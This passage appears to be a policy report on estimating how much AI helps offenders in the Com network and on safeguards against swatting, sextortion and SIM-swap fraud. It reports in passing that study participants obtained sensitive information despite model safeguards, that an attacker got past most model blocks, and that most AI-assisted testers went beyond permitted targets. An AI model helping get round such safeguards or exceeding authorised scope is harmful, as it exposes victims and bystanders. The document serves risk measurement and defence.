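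Disclosures about weapons are far from complete, but they are more informative than a refusal rate for harassment, which doesn't define the attacker. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Readers can learn from this whom Anthropic had in mind and how uncertain it was. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no model report that met all of its standards for disclosing chemical and biological tests.

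Frontier safety policies leave out harassment and sextortion, mostly on purpose, and other tests cover part of the gap. Those tests don't measure how much a model helps a particular kind of offender. The policies do cover corporate break-ins, but they set thresholds above most of what the Com has done. Developers could address both problems without treating every threat to a child as a catastrophe. For their child-safety and fraud tests, they could publish the details that Amazon's researchers published for weapons, including who the attacker was, how long they had and what they could do without the model.

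## Measuring how much AI adds

Evaluators can estimate how much harm AI adds by building a risk model from existing data and expert judgement. The model can cover crimes that nobody could safely imitate, but its estimates are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. Evaluators can also measure part of the added harm in a trial that compares people who have AI with similar people who don't. This gives firmer evidence than a risk model, but on a narrower question.

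### Estimating with a risk model

In December 2025, a group led by the nonprofit SaferAI published one of the first such estimates for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying four factors:

**actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success**

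They first estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, then for one in which attackers use it fully. The difference between the two totals is AI's contribution.

Murray and colleagues applied this formula to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, to list the steps each attack requires. They multiplied the chances of completing each step, so AI that raises the chance at one step from 50% to 80% makes the whole attack 1.6 times as likely to succeed.

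There is very little data on how a model's abilities change these factors, so the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts about one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts looked at hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two public benchmarks and estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve those tasks. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They also wrote down their reasons, discussed disagreements in an online workshop, and then made a second, final set of estimates. A simulation repeatedly picked one expert and drew values from that expert's ranges, so the result reflects both the experts' average view and how much they disagreed.

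The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Estimates for the Com would probably vary at least as much, since even the FBI says only that the Com has thousands of members.

For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in place of experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both humans and the model assessed, the model's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The results for the eight scenarios that only the model assessed therefore need particular caution. The AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase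 was in amateur phishing, the scenario closest to what a newcomer to the Com might try. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

Their model counts only economic harm and doesn't include improvements in defence. The researchers also had no benchmark for social engineering, so they had to infer AI's effect on it from hacking tasks. An evaluator could keep the formula but measure harm differently, for example by counting armed police responses for swatting or coerced children for sextortion.

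### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people each attempt a crime twice a year and succeed 5% of the time. Once AI is available, 1,200 people each attempt it three times a year and succeed 6% of the time.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | 1,200 | 20% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% | 20% |
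| **Incidents per year** | **100** | **216** | **116%** |
| Incidents if something else limits them to 150 | 100 | 150 | 50% |

No factor rose by more than half, but the number of incidents more than doubled, because 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.2 is 2.16. If each incident causes £10,000 of harm, the yearly harm rises from £1 million to £2.16 million. An evaluator who tested only the chance of success would have seen it rise from 5% to 6% and might have called the effect negligible.

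This calculation assumes the 200 extra people are as capable as everyone else. They may well be less capable, since they didn't attempt the crime before AI. If they succeeded only 2% of the time, the total would be 192 incidents instead of 216.

AI may add less when every success depends on something it can't supply. SIM swapping, for example, might depend on a few phone company insiders who can handle 150 swaps a year between them. Incidents would then stop at 150, and AI would add 50 incidents instead of 116. A limit of 100 would eliminate the increase, while a limit of 300 would not affect it. Swatting has no obvious limit of this kind, because a caller needs neither an insider nor a buyer.

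A limit on incidents can also make the data misleading. With 3,600 attempts and only 150 incidents, the success rate would be about 4.2%, lower than before AI, even though AI had made each attacker more capable. The harm from each incident could also still grow. If AI let attackers take 20% more from every victim, the total taken would be £1.8 million, 80% more than without AI.

Evaluators can also calculate how much each factor contributed to the increase. Murray and colleagues do this with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. By their method, the extra attempts account for about 53% of the growth in this example before any limit applies, and the other two factors for just under 24% each. In their own nine scenarios, attempts per actor were never the largest cause of change. The reasons the AI-simulated experts gave included a greater risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure.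 Neither would necessarily restrain a Com member who has free evenings and doesn't fear arrest, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that result applies to the Com.

### Designing a trial

Researchers can replace some of these guesses with measurements by running a trial. They randomly decide which participants get AI, so the groups differ in skill and background only by chance, and then compare how many in each group complete a task.

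The participants have to be adults. Asking 15-year-olds to practise breaking into networks or deceiving people could harm them or draw them towards crime, and a parent's consent wouldn't change that. People aged 18 to 20 with little relevant skill are the closest acceptable substitute, but they will differ from many newcomers. For example, most already sound like adults on the phone, so a trial would underestimate how much a synthetic voice helps a child.

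Researchers also have to replace the crimes with harmless tasks. The table suggests some.

| Crime | Possible substitute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate break-in | Reaching a marked file on an isolated practice network | Defenders who notice and respond |
| Help-desk fraud | Persuading a paid actor to reset a fictional employee's password | Staff who don't know they are in a study |
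| Doxing | Finding a fictional person's address in invented records | The risk of exposing the wrong person |
| Swatting | Keeping up a harmless invented story on a call with a paid actor | The emergency and the willingness to endanger someone |
| Sextortion | Keeping up several friendly conversations with paid adults | Coercion, images and children |

Results from a substitute task mean less the more the task differs from the crime. For example, holding five friendly conversations at once does not show that someone could control a frightened child. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about outcomes that are easy to score but miss the ability that researchers care about. People who don't know which participants had AI should judge the results.

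#### What the control group gets

The control group should have access to ordinary search engines, video sites and the ready-made tools beginners already use. Some participants should also have a human helper, because members of the Com often do.

Keeping AI away from the control group is difficult because search engines now include AI answers and participants can use a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, mentions both problems and adds that participants who know each other may share what they learn. Researchers can block AI on the equipment they provide and ask participants afterwards whether they used it elsewhere.

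A control group without AI shows what AI as a whole contributes, but it is increasingly unrealistic because most teenagers can already use a chatbot. A developer deciding whether to release a new model also needs to know what that model adds to existing ones, which requires another group that uses an older model.

#### Time, groups and models

Teenagers who fail at first can try again later, so a study should give participants several sessions and unlimited attempts. Researchers should record every attempt and the time to the first success. If both groups eventually succeed but the group with AI takes half as long, a count of successes alone would not show the difference.

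Some participants should work in groups, for example with one member who is good on the phone and another who knows networks. Researchers should assign whole groups to each condition, because if friends share information, giving AI to only some of them would make the comparison less clear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting results separately for different kinds of user. It argues that organised groups can turn information into action by pooling skills, while lone actors remain limited by their expertise. But in the Com, AI could help groups less than individuals if it mainly replaces a knowledgeable friend. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by including both groups and individuals in a trial.

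The trial should cover both open-weight models and hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. The hosted models should keep their normal safeguards, because offenders would use them in that form. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested two leading open-weight models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that such models match what the best closed models could do about four months earlier. A result for a hosted model could therefore soon apply to an open-weight model whose use nobody monitors.

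Models also change during a long trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Changing models and participants' uneven skill with AI were among the main difficulties. Researchers can keep the same model version throughout and train all participants before the trial begins, though the training may make them more skilled with AI than a typical newcomer.

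### How many participants a trial needs

Suppose that 20% of novices complete a task without AI, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 40%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. The average of the two completion rates is 30%, so the number of people needed in each group is:

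**n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)²**

The result is slightly over 81, so each group needs 82 people, or 164 in total. If 16% of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit about 98 per group to finish with 82.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more participants. A rise in the completion rate from 20% to 30% takes 294 per group to detect. A rise from 5% to 10% takes 435, even though it doubles the rate, as a rise from 20% to 40% does. Researchers should therefore choose tasks that some novices can already complete. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants across all groups. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would often fail to detect a rise from 20% to 40%.

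*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which raises the number of participants needed per group from 82 to 139. That is sensible for a claim that AI causes a new kind of harm. But with a fixed number of participants, a stricter level makes a study more likely to miss a real danger, which may worry a safety team more than a false alarm.

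Studies also need more participants when people work in groups, because members of a group tend to get similar results. For groups of four with a correlation of 0.2 between members' results, each condition needs 1.6 times as many people, or 132 in 33 groups. If each group succeeds or fails as a whole, each condition needs 82 groups, or 328 people.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial run with volunteers and concludes that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. A small study with close observation can show where beginners get stuck, which a completion rate can't. But a developer that has tied its safeguards to a certain amount of uplift needs to estimate how much uplift there is. The two approaches work well together, with a small study to choose suitable tasks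 and a larger one to measure the effect.

### What recent trials found

#### Biosecurity

The most striking result comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts without AI took four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three.

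Models working alone often did even better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

This fourfold figure measures correct answers, not successful attacks, and a laboratory trial found no such gain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 adult novices to work with or without AI. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

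That doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference, since they tested only for an improvement. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI tended to get further through the tasks. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, but the plausible range ran from a decrease to a 2.6-fold increase.

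Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which is why a control group needs access to video.

The Com's crimes include tasks similar to those in both trials. Doxing consists mostly of searching and matching records on a screen, so AI might help with it as it did with the computer tasks. Calling a help desk is more like the laboratory work, because someone may know exactly what to say and still fail to say it convincingly.

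Earlier biosecurity trials were often too small to be conclusive. One of the studies that Gupta and colleagues compare randomly assigned 15 small teams to conditions and found no significant uplift. A laboratory trial by Anthropic had only eight participants.

#### Hacking

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned, was the largest hacking trial among these studies and found little benefit for beginners. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges. The trial focused on lower-skilled attackers, which makes it more relevant to the Com than most. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and any uplift was too small to be statistically significant. Almost nobody who had AI completed the harder challenges.

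RAND reached a very different conclusion about newer systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., June 2026) compared AI agents' performance with humans' and concluded that the AI available in April 2026 had made offensive hacking much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. The comparison mainly shows what agents can do, and a novice using one might still choose a poor target or stop too early. But the earlier trial is now weak evidence that beginners gain little, because someone using an agent can leave most of the work to it.

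AI had already helped novices with a narrower skill. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what programs did without seeing the original code. With AI, novices understood the programs about twice as fast and reached the experts' level, while experts gained almost nothing. Understanding a program is only one part of an attack, so this result doesn't contradict RAND's trial.

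People who already had experience showed the clearest gain from AI in a whole attack. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 security testers by experience and gave one member of each pair a coding agent running an open-weight DeepSeek model. Each tester had eight hours to attack an isolated practice network.

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed security findings | 5.6 | 15.3 |
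| Testers who got results from the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Testers who went outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The same agent working without a human made 22 findings but never got into the internal network. Human direction still mattered, so skilled hackers in the Com could probably gain a great deal from such tools. The test doesn't show that newcomers would, because nearly all the testers had substantial practical experience.

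The last row of the table matters for harm to bystanders. The testers were told which targets were off limits, but most of those using AI went beyond those limits. Yu and colleagues found that human involvement alone didn't prevent this. A trial that counts only completed tasks wouldn't record these violations.

There is still little evidence about complete beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested an agent with one main participant, a systems engineer who had never hacked anything. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically attempt, but used them to test AI-generated code. Researchers could adapt such tasks for a trial with a control group.

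The amount AI helped varied across these trials, so they don't give a single figure for its contribution. Novices gained most on tasks that mainly involved finding and understanding information. Their gains were small or uncertain when they had to carry out a long practical task themselves. In hacking, AI agents may remove much of the difficulty of carrying out such tasks, but none of these trials tested whether AI helps a novice deceive someone over the phone.

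### What trials cannot capture

Participants in a trial have permission to do the task, know that the victim is fictional, and won't be arrested. Their results show what people can do with AI, but not how many would use it to hurt someone. Of the terms in the risk formula, a trial can measure the chance of success fairly well, the number of attempts less well, and the number of actors hardly at all.

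Cruelty is the hardest part of offenders' behavior to reproduce in an experiment. A member who enjoys controlling a victim may continue for months after a paid participant would have lost interest. AI might make cruelty less satisfying, but it could also make it easier by putting distance between the offender and the victim. Researchers can't ethically test this by having participants coerce someone.

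Researchers can imitate some peer pressure, for example by letting groups compete on a public ranking. Some members of the Com say others blackmailed them into offending, but researchers can't do that to participants. They also can't reproduce the effect of friends who have spent years treating crime as an achievement.

Willingness to risk arrest is slightly easier to study. Researchers could ask participants whether they would rather make an awkward but harmless call themselves or let software speak for them. If many refused to call but accepted the software, that would suggest AI can lower a social barrier as well as a technical one, though it wouldn't show that they would risk prison.

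### What court records and account data could add

Court records describe people who did take that risk. A seized phone may contain the offender's instructions to an AI system and messages that reveal a motive or pressure from others. Researchers could record the same details for every case, including the offender's age, earlier offences and accomplices, the number of victims and the stage at which AI helped. They should distinguish cases where investigators looked for AI use and found none from cases where nobody looked, because otherwise better forensic work would look like a rise in AI-assisted crime.

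These records would help most in estimating the harm per success and the number of attempts. For example, researchers could compare how many victims similar offenders reached with and without AI. This would be weaker evidence than a trial, because more determined offenders may be more likely to use AI. Court records also cover only people the police caught, and AI systems may change completely before a case reaches court.

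Developers' records are much more current. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched 13,873 actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Murray and colleagues use the same catalogue to divide attacks into steps, so researchers could use data like these to see where attackers ask for help and which estimates most need checking.

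Account records could also show how often users try again after a refusal and how long they persist, which paid trials don't measure well. But they show only the misuse that a developer detects. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a full assessment, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample of offenders. As with reports from platforms, one person may have several accounts, and a rise in bans may mean only that detection has improved. Developers could make the figures comparable over time by applying the same detection method to samples from different months and publishing how many accounts they checked.

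Sudden changes to a product can also provide evidence. For example, researchers could have compared reports of fabricated images before and after X restricted image editing on Grok's public account. If a developer introduces a feature in one country before another, researchers could compare the two countries. Paskov and colleagues list such natural experiments among the solutions their interviewees proposed. These experiments work best when reporting habits stay the same and offenders can't easily switch to another tool.

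An evaluator can then put these measurements back into the risk formula as ranges. In the invented example with 1,200 actors, suppose account data show that each actor makes between two and four attempts a year. At a 6% success rate, the total would be between 144 and 288 incidents. If the evaluator instead knew that each actor made three attempts, but could only narrow the success rate to between 5.5% and 6.5% from a trial, the total would be between 198 and 234. Here, better data on how often people try would improve the estimate more than a larger trial would.

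## Choosing safeguards

Safeguards against these crimes work by making something offenders need harder to get again, such as a convincing voice or a child's trust. AI developers can intervene earliest, while an offender is still preparing. Phone companies and employers can intervene when someone asks them for a number or a password, and platforms can intervene when an offender approaches a child or threatens to post an image. Emergency operators have to act once a hoax caller is on the line. Punishment comes last, and it prevents crime only if it changes what the offender, or someone like them, does next.

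### Controls on AI tools

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block others. These measures require few resources and probably stop many people who ask only once. Persistent users are harder to stop. After late 2024, forum members had more trouble finding ways around safeguards, but the attacker who broke into 14 companies got past most of the blocks he met. An offender can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Stricter refusals also hurt people who mean no harm. A security tester needs much of the same help as a thief, and a girl who describes the threats against her may use the same words as the person making them. A model does more good by telling her where to get help than by ending the conversation.

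Account monitoring can reveal patterns that no single message shows, and Anthropic used it to find the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. Its main drawback is the loss of privacy. If 1,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users were planning one of these crimes, an automated filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 offenders and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be an offender. These numbers are invented, but any search for a rare crime has this problem. A developer can limit the intrusion by passing an account to a human reviewer only after several warning signs, such as repeated searches for one person's address combined with threats. Monitoring still works poorly against offenders who use stolen accounts.

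Companies that monitor their services have to report some of what they find to the authorities. US law requires online companies to tell NCMEC about apparent child sexual exploitation once they know of it, but does not require them to look for it. Companies have more discretion over whether to report a planned swatting, and US privacy law lets them disclose a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. A report helps only if investigators can act on it. One that identifies an account and the child its user is threatening could stop an offence, but Amazon's 1.1 million reports about training data gave investigators no leads.

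Because offenders are often minors, a developer can use age checks to turn off features for them, such as editing photographs of real people. It can estimate a user's age from behaviour or ask for a face scan or identity document. But this wouldn't restrict the adults in these networks, and a teenager can borrow an adult's account. The data collected for these checks can also be stolen. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. Such documents contain the details that doxers want, so a company that collects them should delete them as soon as the check is complete.

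Voice-cloning services can ask for proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning, for example by having them read out a randomly chosen sentence. Consumer Reports assessed six of these products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical check of this kind. A consent check would mainly protect families from calls in a relative's voice. It would do little for help desks, where a generic adult voice is usually enough to deceive staff. Companies that sell automated calling could protect help desks better by confirming who their customers are and limiting how many calls a new account can make. These measures would inconvenience small businesses and people who depend on synthetic speech because they cannot speak.

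The Grok episode is the best evidence that limits on image tools work and that partial limits leave a gap. X's restrictions on the public Grok account did not apply to Grok's app. A developer therefore has to apply the same limit to every product that uses the model.

Account-based controls don't work on an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. Developers can filter abuse material out of the training data, and websites that host models can remove versions adapted to make sexual images of real people, but neither measure removes copies that people have already downloaded. The other safeguards matter more as open-weight models improve, because most of them work regardless of which software the offender used.

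### Phone numbers and passwords

A phone company can stop a SIM swap by properly confirming the customer's identity before it moves the number. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), Lee, Kaiser and colleagues tested ten prepaid accounts at each of five US carriers and found that all five carriers relied on weak checks. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US carriers, adopted rules in November 2023 that require secure checks, an immediate alert to the customer and a free option to lock the account. It later postponed the July 2024 compliance deadline.

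Stricter checks on phone number transfers delay honest customers who have lost a phone, and they don't stop an employee who takes bribes or gives away a login. Carriers can reduce that risk by requiring a second employee to approve a transfer and by giving staff physical security keys, which don't produce a code that a caller could trick them into revealing. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can make a stolen number less valuable by no longer sending login codes by text message.

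At a help desk, the equivalent safeguard is to end the call and ring the employee back on a number already on file. This works equally well against a human caller, a voice clone and an AI agent, because the decision no longer depends on how the caller sounds. Little published evidence shows how many attacks it prevents, but its cost is easier to estimate. A company that resets 200 passwords a week and spends six extra minutes on each would use 20 hours of staff time a week, or about £26,000 a year at £25 an hour. The judge put the cost of the TfL attack at about £25 million, so the check would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack in roughly a thousand years. Even if employees' lost time made it ten times as expensive, it would still be worth the money for a large organisation.

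Calling an employee back fails if the attacker already controls the employee's number, so this check depends on the phone company's safeguards. For accounts with wide powers, an employer can require an in-person visit or a video call with a manager who knows the employee. Outsourced help desks also have to follow the rule, and it has to apply to executives, since an attacker will impersonate anyone who is exempt.

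### Hoax emergency calls

The earliest defence against swatting is to keep the target's address private. California residents can send a single deletion request that goes to all registered data brokers (companies that sell personal information), and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. Deletion makes an address harder to buy but doesn't remove it from leaked databases or sites like Doxbin.

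Emergency operators can look for signs of swatting, such as an internet phone number or a report that doesn't fit the location. Seattle's police let people who fear swatting register their address in advance, so that officers know a call about it may be false. Such a register needs good security because it lists the homes of people someone may want to harm.

Dispatchers cannot ignore calls that look suspicious. Suppose that 20 of 100 hostage calls are hoaxes, and that a set of warning signs flags 15 of the hoaxes and 8 of the genuine calls. A dispatcher who sent nobody to the flagged calls would leave eight real emergencies without help. Officers should still respond to flagged calls, but they can phone the address, speak to neighbours or watch the building before they force a door. These checks cause delays that are dangerous in a real emergency, so police should reserve them for calls with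 several warning signs.

### Contact and images on platforms

Offenders need access to a child before they can win trust or make a credible threat. Platforms can stop adult strangers from messaging children, but this helps less when the offender is another teenager the child has been playing with for weeks. Offenders also move victims from a game to a private chat on another service, so each company may see only part of the crime. In 2023 an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched Lantern, a programme that lets companies share information about accounts that break their child-safety rules. But one company's mistake may put an innocent user under suspicion on several services, so each company should investigate before it acts on another's warning.

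Payment companies can help too. In November 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance partnered with the Internet Watch Foundation to help identify people who use its platform to buy and sell abuse material. The partnership could expose people who sell recordings, but not members who trade them for status.

Image matching, which relies on digital fingerprints called hashes, can reduce an offender's power to expose a victim. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has recommended that certain services use it for intimate images shared without consent (*Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026). Ofcom suggests a database such as StopNCII, which is for adults. Under-18s can use NCMEC's Take It Down, which creates the hash on their own device, so they don't have to send anyone the picture. In Britain they can also use Report Remove, but they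 have to upload the image so that analysts can assess it before creating a hash.

A victim who has a copy of the image, real or fabricated, can use these services before the offender posts it. Participating platforms may then block the upload, which weakens the threat. The method fails on platforms that don't take part, and it can't detect an image the offender has never shown anyone. Offenders can also send images through encrypted messages, which the platform cannot examine. Scanning on the user's own phone would cover those messages but would mean inspecting everyone's private pictures.

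If an image does appear, removal duties limit how long it stays up. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image, whether authentic or AI-made, Mondaq reports. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule and has announced a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or provide no way to make them (FTC, 2026). The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Two days is still long enough for a whole school to see a picture. The rule will help most when an image keeps reappearing, and least when the offender intends to show it only to the victim's parents.

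Britain has also legislated for a 48-hour limit, and people who fail to comply can be held personally criminally liable, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Ofcom planned to consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect the duty. In November, it proposed tougher rules on child abuse material, including AI-made material, with fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue, according to International Business Times UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

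### The law in the US, UK and EU

| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated intimate images | Crime to publish or threaten to publish since 19 May 2025; 48-hour removal since 19 May 2026 | Crime to share or threaten to share since 31 January 2024, and to create or request since 6 February 2026 | Countries must make sharing or threatening to share a crime by 14 June 2027 |
| AI tools built to make sexual or abuse images | Main federal laws cover the images, not the tools | Nudifying tools: 29 June 2026. Abuse-image generators: law passed, but not in force in late August 2026 | Ban on nudifying apps, reportedly from December 2026 |
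| Swatting | General laws on threats and hoaxes, including a 2004 hoax law | General laws, including a false-communications offence in force since 31 January 2024 | National laws |

For sextortion, the rules on threats matter most, because an offender may never publish anything. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to threaten to publish a fabricated image, with higher penalties if the person shown is a minor. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 covers threats to share intimate deepfakes. Lawtons' *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?* explains that British law already prohibited indecent images of children, including AI-made ones, with prison terms of up to ten years. The newer offence of creating or requesting an intimate deepfake therefore mainly protects adults. DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) notes that requesting an image is a crime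 even if nobody makes it.

Britain has gone further than the US in targeting tools. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service, so the law covers an adapted model that someone shares as a download. A court asks whether a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for that use. Anyone charged has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent it from generating images of people who hadn't consented. A company that releases an image editor with no such safeguards therefore takes a legal risk as well as a reputational one. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

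Another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers generators made or adapted to produce child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, and possession alone is an offence, whereas the offence for nudifying tools does not cover possession. This matters for the Com, where one member may adapt a model and many others keep copies. The government's factsheet on the Act states that the offence targets offenders who optimise models to make abuse material and will not criminalise AI developers. It also describes a power to authorise organisations to possess such generators for testing. Evaluators in Britain should check whether they need this authorisation before they handle one.

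According to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, the Act also makes it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and lets ministers write further rules on illegal AI-generated material and on the use of AI in serious offences.

EU countries have until June 2027 to apply a 2024 directive on violence against women. It covers manipulated intimate images and some doxing, where someone publishes a person's details to incite others to harm them. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology website, reported in May that changes to the EU's AI Act included a ban on nudifying apps, which would apply from December. The evidence for this ban is thinner than for the directive.

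These laws have little effect if police don't enforce them. Refuge, a British charity for survivors of domestic abuse, calls conviction rates for intimate-image offences "woefully low" and wants mandatory training for police and prosecutors. Swatting has a similar problem. General laws already allow prison sentences for it, but investigators often need years to identify the caller.

### Investigations and arrests

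Project Compass is the main international operation against the Com. Europol coordinates it, and 28 countries support it by sharing information and working jointly on cases. CyberScoop's *Project Compass is Europol's new playbook for taking on The Com* reports the operation's results from its start in January 2025 to February 2026. Police arrested 30 people and fully or partly identified 179 perpetrators. They also identified up to 62 victims and safeguarded four.

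The gap between the last two figures deserves more attention than the number of arrests. Investigators may know a victim only as a face in a recording or a username in another country, and helping her requires local police and social workers. The 179 also include people police have only partly identified. Nixon told CyberScoop that "early numbers" like these are what success looks like. Nixon also argued that the Com is easier to deal with than crime from hostile states. Members usually live in countries whose police will cooperate, which supports this argument.

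Investigators flagged the 4,340 links in the summer of 2026 as part of a related action. Europol wanted to limit propaganda, find leads and improve platforms' response. The material included manuals that groups wrote to teach members grooming, doxing and swatting. Removing a manual could slow newcomers, though members can repost it or explain its contents in a chat. The announcement did not include the number of links that platforms removed.

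The most significant recent US case concerns a 17-year-old from Maine. *Jail time for Maine child in 764 marks turning point* (Kapko, 2026) reports that this was the first child federal authorities had charged and brought to judgment over involvement in 764. The judge found that the teenager had conspired to sexually exploit a child, distributed abuse material, cyberstalked victims and sent threats, among other offences. The Bangor Daily News (2026) also lists identity theft. The judge ordered detention followed by supervision, but officials did not disclose for how long.

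Federal authorities rarely take such cases. They can refer a juvenile to a state, bring delinquency proceedings or, for serious offences, ask a court to try the juvenile as an adult, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Juvenile Delinquents and Federal Criminal Law* (2023). In the Maine case, they brought delinquency proceedings. If a juvenile is still 17 when the court decides such a case, detention must end by the age of 21. Adults face much longer sentences. In August 2026, a judge sentenced Kyle Spitze, aged 27, to 77 years, according to ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years* (2026). Prosecutors have also begun to use terrorism law. They charged Baron Martin with conspiracy to provide material support to terrorists, as Levine reports in *DOJ, in a first, brings terrorism charge against alleged member of 764* (2025).

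### Punishment or diversion

Nixon, who has followed these groups for years, argues that leniency towards minors has shaped the Com. She told Kapko that a federal "loophole" encourages members to do as much harm as they can before they turn 18 and then recruit children to do the "dirty work". Her argument fits the Swedish boy's account that an older member told him he had little to fear. If Nixon is right, the Maine case could reduce recruitment by making that assurance less believable.

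Research on young offenders in general suggests that they tend to reoffend less when kept out of court. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2010), in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, combined 29 controlled trials and found that taking juveniles through the formal justice system did not reduce later offending and tended to increase it. Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere (2018), in *Police-initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior*, reviewed 19 evaluations of programmes in which police kept young people out of court. Their results imply that if half of those who went through the usual process reoffended, about 44% of the diverted group would.

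That benefit is modest and was found mainly among low-risk young people who had committed ordinary offences. The findings apply better to a 14-year-old after a first hoax call or a minor break-in than to someone who has spent two years coercing girls. That person is not low-risk, and victims need protection from them whatever a programme might achieve.

Warnings have worked on at least one kind of young cybercriminal. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for search adverts telling people who looked for "booter" services that using them was illegal. These services flood a website with traffic for a small fee. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks in Britain stayed flat during the campaign while they rose in the US. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single service reduced attacks only briefly,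 but a coordinated FBI operation in December 2018 cut them by about a third for at least ten weeks.

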